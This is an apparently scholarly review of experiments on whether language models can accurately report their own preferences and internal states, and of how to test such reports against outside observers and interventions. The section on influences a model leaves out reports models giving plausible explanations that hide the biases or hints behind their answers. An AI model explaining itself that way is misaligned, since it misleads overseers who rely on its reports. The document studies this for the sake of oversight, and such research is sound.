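The natural observer of a language model is another language model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A typical question was what the second character of the model's answer to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned one model on correct answers to such questions about itself, and a different model on the same facts about the first. They then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new questions.

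| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Prediction by the model itself | Prediction by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result cannot be due to one of them being the better predictor. More training data did not let the outside model catch up. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning and found that its predictions still matched what it did, which a stored list of facts about its old behaviour would not explain. However, the model was no better than the outsider at predicting whether a user's opinion would sway its answer. An overseer would care far more about that than about the second character of an answer. In the version published in 2025, Binder and colleagues describe their subject more narrowly, as introspective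 access to facts about oneself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally computing what it would answer and then reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues point out that this gives the model privileged access without any second-order computation. The lack of second-order computation matters less for preferences, because a simulated report is still grounded in the way the model chooses. But reporting a decision weight is harder than the task Binder and colleagues set, which needs only one imagined answer. A decision weight only shows up across many choices, so the model would have to combine several simulations to give a number.

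Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Llama 70B and GPT-4o were built by different companies and trained on different data. Each may therefore predict itself better than the other can without having any insight into itself, just as a Londoner may predict a neighbour's taste in flats better than a visitor could. The size of the advantage then depends on how different the two models are.

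Their own experiment controls for this. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one of them grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, compares the probabilities of a model's possible answers to a question such as which of two sentences is better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of any other model. The 21 models ranged from unrelated ones to versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

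They found no such advantage. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Its answers matched the probabilities of closely related models about as well as its own, and the correlation was only 0.03 lower for unrelated models. When they controlled for how similar the models' probabilities were, the remaining effect of being the same model was, if anything, negative. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continued a text. The four sets of 1,000 items included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, for which common knowledge supplies no right answer. The results were the same.

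A model's closest relatives provide weaker evidence about access than unrelated models do, because their probabilities are so similar to its own. Suppose a model's answers depend on its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.25, and those probabilities correlate at 0.9 with a relative's. We would then expect the answers to correlate at 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.22, with the relative's probabilities. A gap of 0.03 is easy to miss even if the access is real. If the two models' probabilities correlate at only 0.5, the gap should be about 0.12. The small gap for unrelated models is therefore stronger evidence against access, provided their probabilities really do correlate that weakly.

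The models also had no training in this kind of report, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs. All language models learn grammar from much the same text, so each has little information about it that the others lack. The weights used for choosing flats may vary more from model to model.

### Tests that the input alone can solve

A model may seem to read its own internal state when the answer is available in its prompt. Song and colleagues showed this with sampling temperature. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature.

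A second test compared three ways of judging the temperature at which a sentence was generated: the model that wrote it reflected on it immediately, the same model judged it later from the prompt and the text, or a different model did. The model that wrote the sentence had no advantage, but none of the accuracies was better than chance, so no difference would be expected. The test shows that these models could not report their temperature. It is weak evidence about whether they have access to anything else, because temperature acts only after the model has computed its probabilities, while a decision weight must affect the computation itself.

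Singh and colleagues examined claims about a model's internal states. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a researcher sorts sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in the model. The model then sees some sentences with their group labels and has to label new ones. Many of the sentences described right and wrong conduct, and the groups largely followed that distinction, so a model could succeed by noticing which sentences were about bad behaviour, without reading its own activations.

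To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before using them to define the groups. The groups still corresponded to a definite pattern in the activations, but no longer to anything obvious in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the groups that Ji-An and colleagues had defined without moral labels. The classifier used the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them, and it did at least as well as the models.

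They ran a similar check on an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but is given a text claiming that it is Rome. The model had to predict, in three categories, how strongly its internal state favoured each answer. The classifier in the table below received only the words for the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome".

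| Task | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier's success shows that the words alone are enough to solve the task, even though the comparison favours the classifier, which learned from a set drawn from 450 examples while the models saw 30. A model's success therefore cannot show that it consulted its internal state, though it might have. Failure on the shuffled labels is only weak evidence that a model lacks insight into its preferences, since a person with excellent insight into her taste in flats could not report an arbitrary pattern of activity in her brain.

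Studies of decision weights should therefore check the report prompt for cues to the answer. If a researcher asks a model how heavily it weighs noise while showing it two flats, one beside a motorway, the example may suggest the answer. Training a small classifier to predict the recovered weights from the prompts alone would reveal such cues.

Aoki and colleagues tried to remove every cue from the text. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal computed from it. A model repeated the same sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each one. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, for instance from how positive in tone they were. The model was told only to maximise the score. Positive activations raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another, and in a third the score was random. Since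 the sentence stayed the same, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

Aoki and colleagues ran this with four models, three kinds of text and five layers, and also asked the models each time to classify the sentence as, for example, positive or negative. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, far more than chance would produce. But the results were uneven, with 19 of 30 tests significant for Qwen3-8B and only 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All effects were small, less than half a standard deviation for the activations.

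Some of the 45 may not reflect control. In the plotted tests of tone, the activations became more positive over time in all three conditions. This drift would have raised the scores when positivity earned points and lowered them when it lost points. A model that simply reacts to good news with more positive activations would then show the expected difference without trying to change anything. Tests of tone produced the largest number of significant results, 24 out of 40.

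The experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, but a model could lack that control and still report its states. Most people can say that they are hungry but cannot stop being hungry at will. As Aoki and colleagues say, failure doesn't prove that the ability is absent. Applying their strict criterion for privileged access to decision weights also requires limiting which texts the observer sees, because an observer can infer the weights from enough of the model's choices.

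### What random weights rule out

Instilling random weights is the simplest protection against common-sense guessing. If half the characters like high ceilings and half dislike them, knowing what most people want doesn't help predict a given character's preference. A fixed guess can still match one character's weights by chance. With five attributes, its correlation with random weights has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average correlation over 100 characters should stay within about 0.1 of zero.

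The weights a model learns may shift back towards common sense, but this seems to improve reports based on common sense very little, since the models Plunkett and colleagues tested before any fine-tuning scored close to zero.

The model could still report the weights accurately in other ways. It could have stored a correct description of Macbeth's taste alongside the taste itself, or it could simulate a few of his choices. It could also infer the weights from its earlier choices, unless the researcher asks for the report in a fresh context window.

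An outsider who studied Macbeth's 50 choices in the training examples could also learn a good deal about his weights, so beating an untrained observer shows only that the fine-tuned model learned something from its training. A better test compares the model with an observer that has had the same training.

### Building an observer control

An assessor needs several observers because each tests a different explanation. They should answer the same report question as the model, on the same scale, and the assessor should score their answers against the weights recovered from the model's choices.

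| Observer | What it sees | What it means if it matches the model's report |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | The question and the description of the options | Common sense is enough to explain the accuracy |
| The same model before the weights were instilled | The same | Common sense is enough, even allowing for the model's own habits in using the scale |
| A twin, fine-tuned on the same example choices | The same | What the examples teach is enough, and the report need not reflect anything particular to this model |
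| A different model | The question and a set of the model's choices | The report could be an inference from behaviour |
| A regression | A growing number of the model's choices | The number of choices needed shows how much work the report saves |

The observers need a fair chance to guess correctly. Morris and colleagues paid theirs, and the equivalent for a model acting as an observer is training. If the tested model was trained on correct reports, the observer should be trained on as many, or it may do worse merely because it omits minus signs. The observer should also see everything in the tested model's prompt, including any instructions about which character to play, and any of that model's earlier choices that are in its context window.

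How similar the observer should be to the decider depends on what the assessor wants to rule out. The decider wins too easily against a very different model, which is the objection to Binder and colleagues' test. It cannot beat an exact copy, because the copy can simulate the decider's choices by simulating its own. If a near-copy does well where unrelated models fail, the sensible conclusion is that it shares the decider's machinery, which does not prove that the decider's report was a guess.

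The twin avoids the problem if the assessor compares the two models as Song, Mahowald and Hu did. Two copies fine-tuned on the same examples in a different random order will learn slightly different weights. Suppose these weights correlate at 0.85, and the first copy's reports correlate at 0.70 with its own recovered weights. If the reports reflect only what both copies learned from the examples, they should also correlate at about 0.70 with the twin's weights. If they depend on the first copy's particular weights, that correlation should drop to about 0.60 (0.85 × 0.70). With 100 characters and five attributes each, a gap of that size would be easy to detect. The assessor must first recover each copy's weights from two separate sets of choices to check that the differences between the copies are real, because a model's reports can't reflect errors in the regression used to estimate its weights.

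The remaining choice is how much computation to allow the observer. Song and colleagues would allow only as much as the model's report requires. That is a demanding standard for reports of decision weights. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, while Atkinson and colleagues recovered a full set of weights from 16 choices by reading the model's probabilities. An observer who can read probabilities may therefore recover the weights with little more computation than asking for them takes. With a commercial model that shows only its answers, the observer might need 50 choices or more, and the report would save much of that work. It seems best to plot the observer's accuracy against the number of choices it has seen, and to state where it exceeds the report's accuracy.

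If the flat-hunting model beats the untrained observers but only ties with its twin, it has learned something true about the weights in its training, and an overseer could use its report until later training changes the model's preferences. If it beats the twin too, the report reflects something particular to this model, though perhaps not the weights themselves. A quirk of the fine-tuning could have shifted the model's choices and its stored description in the same direction, and no outside observer could distinguish that from a report that depends on the weights. If an observer who has seen only a handful of the model's choices beats the model, an overseer can watch what the model picks instead of asking it.

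## Testing whether the report and the choice share a cause

The flat-hunting model's report and its choices may have separate causes, even if the model describes its weights better than any outside observer. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see what else changes.

### Two routes to an accurate report

Morris and Plunkett use the term causal bypassing for an accurate report that is not caused by the state it describes. The diagrams show a model trained on choices that favour quiet flats, with and without causal bypassing.

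```
Grounded report

training ---> noise weight ---> choices
                   |
                   +----------> report

Causal bypassing

training ---> noise weight ---------> choices
    |
    +-------> stored description ---> report
```

In both diagrams, different training would change the choices and the report together, so an experimenter who instils a weight of −80 and gets the answer "−80" can't tell which diagram is right. Changing only the noise weight after training would show which one is. A grounded report would change along with the choices, while a stored description would stay at −80.

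A model could also use both routes. Suppose its reported weight is a mixture of the current weight w and a stored description m:

report = g · w + (1 − g) · m

If w and m both start at −80, the report is −80. If the experimenter then moves w to −40 and the report moves only to −60, g is one half. So the intervention can measure how much a report depends on the weight, as well as whether it does.

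Morris and Plunkett say that an ideal intervention would change only the chosen state and its effects. Nobody can guarantee such precision yet, so researchers have to judge whether their intervention could plausibly have affected the report other than through that state.

### A model that learned to choose before it could report

Atkinson and colleagues could compare two versions of the same Qwen3-32B model, saved after 1,000 and 3,000 steps of training on choices. Both versions had learned the preferences, but the accuracy of their reports rose from 0.25 in the earlier version to 0.83 in the later one. An internal difference between them might therefore show what accurate reporting requires.

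They first switched off the adapter, which held what the model had learned, at the first layer, then at the first two, and so on through all 64. They also did this starting from the last layer. At each stage they measured how well the choices and reports still matched the intended weights. They took the layer at which the match had changed by half as a rough location for the learned preferences. In the version that reported accurately, this point came five or six layers earlier than in the other version.

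If a model works out Prometheus's taste in hotels in a late layer, any mechanism in earlier layers for describing that taste can't use the result. Atkinson and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about why storing preferences in earlier layers helps, but they don't know why the preferences move.

They tested the hypothesis by freezing some layers, which means leaving them unchanged during training. When they trained an adapter on all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model chose well but reported badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate, and its choices still had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the intended weights. The improvement could have come from training fewer parameters, so they also tried training only the later layers. The accuracy of the reports was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers, and negative when they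 froze only the first 5, 10 or 15.

Layer freezing is better evidence than layer removal, because the experimenters decided where the model could store what it learned. But it shows only that storing this in early layers makes reports more accurate. Early layers might also be a better place to store a separate description of the decision weights, in which case the reports would improve without depending on the weights themselves.

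### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the same parts of the model produce the choice and the report. Their method, attribution patching, estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer without removing the parts one by one. They used it in four steps.

1. They froze the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and trained a second, much smaller adapter on top of each, using choices by a single character that neither version had seen. They kept 32 pairs of these adapters. Both members of a pair chose well (at least 0.9), but the one on the late version had a report accuracy above 0.9 and the other was below 0.3.
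2. They turned each small adapter up gradually from off to on while the model answered choice prompts, and estimated how much each of the adapter's outputs contributed to the change in the answer.
3. They did the same with report prompts, counting only the numbers in the model's answer.
4. They compared the two lists of contributions.

If aⱼ is the contribution of output j to the choice and bⱼ is its contribution to the report, the similarity of the lists is

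similarity = Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² · Σ bⱼ²)

The similarity between the two lists of contributions is 1 if the outputs contribute to both tasks in the same proportions, and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. For example, if three outputs contribute 6, 3 and 0 to the choice and 5, 4 and 1 to the report, the similarity is 0.97. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 6 to the report, it is 0.07.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both their reports and their choices. The inaccurate ones also relied most on layer 38 for their reports, but they relied most on layer 49 for their choices, so whatever drove those choices came too late to inform the reports.

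These scores only estimate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They ranked the parts of each small adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even parts chosen at random recovered more of the effect in accurate reporters than in inaccurate ones.

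This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's accurate reports about its decision weights can share a cause with its choices. It fits the grounded diagram much better than the bypassing one. A single part of an adapter could still hold both a preference and a separate description of it, although these adapters were so small that they had little room for both.

The difference in similarity might also come from some other effect of the extra training, because all the accurate reporters were built on the late version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this with a second analysis, which compared 100 characters within the early version alone. Accuracy varied widely among these characters, and those whose weights the model reported more accurately tended to have higher similarity. But the correlation was only 0.197, with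 a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375, and they treat it as preliminary evidence.

So far, the method also provides little information about an individual model. The similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If the scores in both groups roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than an inaccurate one about 82 per cent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence that a model reports accurately and a low score as weak evidence that it doesn't. Some accurate reporters with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right for unrelated reasons.

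Some of their results remain unexplained. The 4B and 8B models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, yet their reports correlated negatively with their weights, so the reported weights tended to have the wrong sign. This is stranger than a correlation near zero, which guessing would produce. If the reversal were reliable, an assessor could recover the weights by changing the signs, and the reports might well depend on the weights they got wrong. In a check on another model family, Gemma-4, only the 31B model learned to report its weights accurately. Its preferences also sat in earlier layers, but its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

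All of this concerns decision weights on five attributes, which combine as a simple sum and were taught through an adapter that researchers can switch off. A chatbot's own preferences about flats come from its whole training and may be spread through billions of parameters. Researchers can't switch these preferences off in the same way, so they must first find a way to isolate them before comparing the parts of the model behind its choices and its reports.

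### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also skip the training and alter the activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with a technique called concept injection. The researcher records a model's activations while it processes text about a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral text. The difference is a vector v, a list of numbers that stands for the concept. The researcher then adds it to the activations h at some layer while the model is doing something else:

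h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and almost never claimed to detect a thought when there was none.

Morris and Plunkett thought this experiment avoided causal bypassing, at least for the first half of the question. The concept of bread is unrelated to injection, and they saw no direct way for a bread vector to make a model answer "yes". Naming bread correctly is weak evidence that the model noticed anything, because the vector can make it talk about bread anyway.

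A commenter on their post objected that a vector that makes the model inclined to talk about bread may also make it answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept, because "yes" gives it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing had to talk about a concept of its choice, which gave it the same opening after "no". A follow-up comment reports similar results, which weakens the objection considerably. The same comment suggests a harder test, in which the prompt names a different concept from the injected one, so that a model that was only inclined to talk about bread would have a reason to say "no".

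Singh and colleagues asked whether models that say "yes" are detecting an injection or only something odd. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there was nothing, they often reported an injected thought, though neither option described the manipulation well. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The manipulation was written in the prompt, so these models' claims of an injection aren't evidence that they distinguish a change in their activations from a strange instruction. Singh and colleagues do not conclude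 that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach them the distinction.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) accept that models detect something and ask how much the models know about it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at many layers and strengths, and counted only the coherent answers.

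| Measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Its correct guesses also came later in the answer than its wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses the concept, and that if the steering towards bread continues, it eventually guesses "bread".

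Some of the detections may also reflect a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where these rates differed, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes does not explain all of the detections.

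Concept injection shows that a state inside a model can influence what the model says about itself, but this is only loosely relevant to preferences. Detecting a sudden disturbance requires only one bit of information. A report of a decision weight must specify the attribute, whether the weight is positive or negative, and how large it is, and models recovered this kind of content worst in these experiments. A dislike of noise that the model has had since training is also not a disturbance, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would miss it. Lederman and Mahowald themselves say that knowledge of preferences may work differently.

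Training can make a model better at identifying injected concepts. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a lightly fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not met in training. Such training may bring out an existing ability or build a new one. An overseer could use either, but only an existing ability would tell us anything about models without this training.

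### Training a model to explain its own workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern inside a model, and to predict how that model's answer will change if a researcher replaces some of its activations or removes part of the prompt. Researchers can check all three kinds of explanation by experiment. For the two kinds of prediction, the team trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain Qwen3-8B.

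| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of replacing activations, fully correct | Effect of removing part of the prompt, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The model that shared Qwen's internal mechanisms explained Qwen better than an equally trained model that did not. When the task was to describe the internal patterns of Llama 3.1 8B, closely related models did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, which Li and colleagues attribute to similar activations. If they are right, an explainer's advantage comes from resembling the target, and a model explaining itself is a special case of this.

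Their design also limits what the result shows about grounding. They trained the explainer but not the target, so the trained Qwen was explaining an earlier version of itself. What happened inside the earlier model could affect the answer only if the researchers passed it on, as they did with the patterns and the replacement activations. In the test that removed part of the prompt, the trained model had to rely on mechanisms inherited from the earlier model. It may have simulated the answer with and without that part.

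That test could easily be adapted to preferences. A researcher could show the model two flats and ask which it would take if both were equally noisy. The model could answer correctly over many pairs only if it had a rough estimate of how much weight it gave to noise. The researcher would then have to change that weight and check that the predictions changed with it, because a model that had learned good predictions during training might keep repeating them after the change.

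### When people explain a choice they did not make

Experimenters can't adjust a person's decision weights, but they can deceive people about what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed 13 per cent of the switches at the time, and about 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for choices they had made. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

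A person who says she chose a photograph of a woman for the earrings, when the woman in the photograph she chose wore none, is not reporting the cause of her choice. She is probably looking at the different photograph now in her hand and finding something to like. This is good evidence that people can sincerely explain a choice with no input from the process that produced it, and that neither they nor the listener can tell that this has happened from how the explanation feels or sounds.

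The experiment is weaker evidence of how well people know their weights. Someone who barely preferred one face has little to remember, and people who miss a switch may not have recognised the photograph. A tenant could also fail to notice that an agent had swapped two similar flats and still know that noise matters twice as much to her as daylight. She could have learned that from earlier choices.

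Detection also depends on how people are questioned. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the person recall in detail how they had made the choice. With that help, people detected 80 per cent of the switches, so the low detection rate is not a fixed limit on what people can know about a choice. But the interview may have improved their memory of the face as well as their access to their reasons, so the result does not show that their reasons were right.

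An assessor can run a similar test on a language model by writing "B" into the context window after the model has chosen flat A, then asking for its decision weights. If the reported weights shift to favour flat B, the model is basing its answer on the text. In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it more often said it had meant the word if he had injected the matching concept into its earlier activations. So that model's account of its own output depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the transcript.

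### Influences that a model leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably included every influence on the answer, there would be little need to ask models for their decision weights. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that it did not in two models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models then picked "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for it. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

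Models trained extensively on written reasoning do better, but still leave a lot out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* cites later work from OpenAI suggesting that larger models with longer written reasoning reveal more about their behaviour.

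A model that leaves an influence out of its explanation may still be able to report it. A tenant who explains in one sentence why she took a flat may not mention the daylight, yet give it the right weight when asked. A model may leave out a hint because nobody asked about it, or because its training rewarded answers that read like sound reasoning. The next step is to ask the model about the influence directly, with a question whose answer can be checked.

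Li and colleagues tested this with hints of the form "Hint: A", chosen so that the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time when asked outright, so its failure went beyond leaving the hint out of its explanations. After training, it was right about the hint's effect far more often than a Llama model trained on the same data, which suggests that Qwen had useful information about itself that it had not been using.

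Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap inside their models. They converted the activations at a middle layer into probabilities for the next word. On trials where a model received an injection but denied it, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times more than on trials with no injection, and the last layers reversed this. The middle layers therefore held information that could have supported a correct answer, but it did not reach the output. The early version of Atkinson's model seems to have had a different problem. It had learned the weights, but apparently in layers too late for the report to use them, so asking it more insistently would not have helped.

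Mentioning an influence doesn't prove access either. Morris and Plunkett point out that a hint in the prompt could affect the answer and, separately, cause the model to mention the hint. Anyone who reads a prompt containing "Hint: A" can say that the hint may have mattered. Similarly, a model choosing between flats that writes "the motorway is a drawback" may only be repeating the listing, and may give noise no weight when it chooses.

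### Changing one weight

The strongest test of whether a model's report depends on its preferences would change the internal state that sets one decision weight, and then see whether the choices and the report move together, by matching amounts, while the other weights stay where they were. It would go like this:

1. Find a state inside the model that controls how strongly noise counts, using choice prompts only. A search that also used the model's reports would tend to find whatever affects the reports.
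2. Change that state by several amounts in both directions, and recover all the weights from new choices each time.
3. Ask for all the weights in fresh context windows, with the same changes in place.
4. Compare how far the recovered and reported weights have moved.

The table shows some possible results, starting from a model that reports its weights perfectly. The intervention halves the noise weight.

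| | Size | Noise | Walk | Noise ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices before | 50 | −100 | −30 | −2 |
| Choices after | 50 | −50 | −30 | −1 |
| Report that depends on the weight | 50 | −50 | −30 | −1 |
| The same report, stretched to fill the scale | 100 | −100 | −60 | −1 |
| Report from a stored description | 50 | −100 | −30 | −2 |
| Half from each source | 50 | −75 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Stored description, with every number halved | 25 | −50 | −15 | −2 |

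The last column compares noise with an attribute that the intervention did not change, because raw numbers can mislead in two ways. In this example, rescaling the recovered weights so that the largest is 100, as Atkinson and colleagues do, would turn the new ones into 100, −100 and −60, and a change to the noise weight alone would look like a change to the others. A model may also rescale its own reports this way. The last row has the opposite problem, since its noise figure matches the new weight only because the intervention shrank every number in the report.

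Another reason the other weights must stay the same is that the altered state might represent which character the model is playing. Changing the character from Prometheus to Thor would change both the choices and the report, even if the model stored Thor's preferences and a description of them in separate places. But a change of character would usually change all the weights, so it is a much less likely explanation if only the noise weight changes.

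The researcher also has to rule out another explanation. The vector could raise the importance of noise in the model's report simply by making the model think about noise, rather than by changing the weight it gives noise when choosing. One check is to ask the model, under the same intervention, how much most tenants care about noise, which should not change its answer. Another is to alter the activations by a random vector of the same size, which should not shift the choices and the report together.

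Atkinson and colleagues come closest to this test, since they change parts of an adapter and look at both tasks. But switching off part of the adapter affects all of a character's weights at once, and they measured how much of the adapter's overall effect came back, not whether one reported number followed one weight. To try to isolate a single weight, a researcher could train two adapters on choices that differ only in the weight given to noise, then use the difference between the adapters as the intervention. If training also stored a description, the difference would contain that too, so the researcher would have to narrow it down to the parts that affect choices.

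Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because the altered state might feed both the choices and a separate description in later layers. Repeating the test at successively later layers would reduce that doubt, since a separate description would have to branch off at some layer. Failing to find a state that controls the noise weight would be harder to interpret, because the model might weigh noise through many small effects scattered across its layers, and its report might draw on all of them.

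Belinda Li would add a test in the other direction: changing what a model says about itself should also change what it does. This seems optional for preferences, because a tenant can know exactly how much she hates noise without being able to talk herself out of it. Still, if training a model to say that it no longer minds noise also made it stop avoiding noisy flats, that would be useful to anyone trying to control the model.
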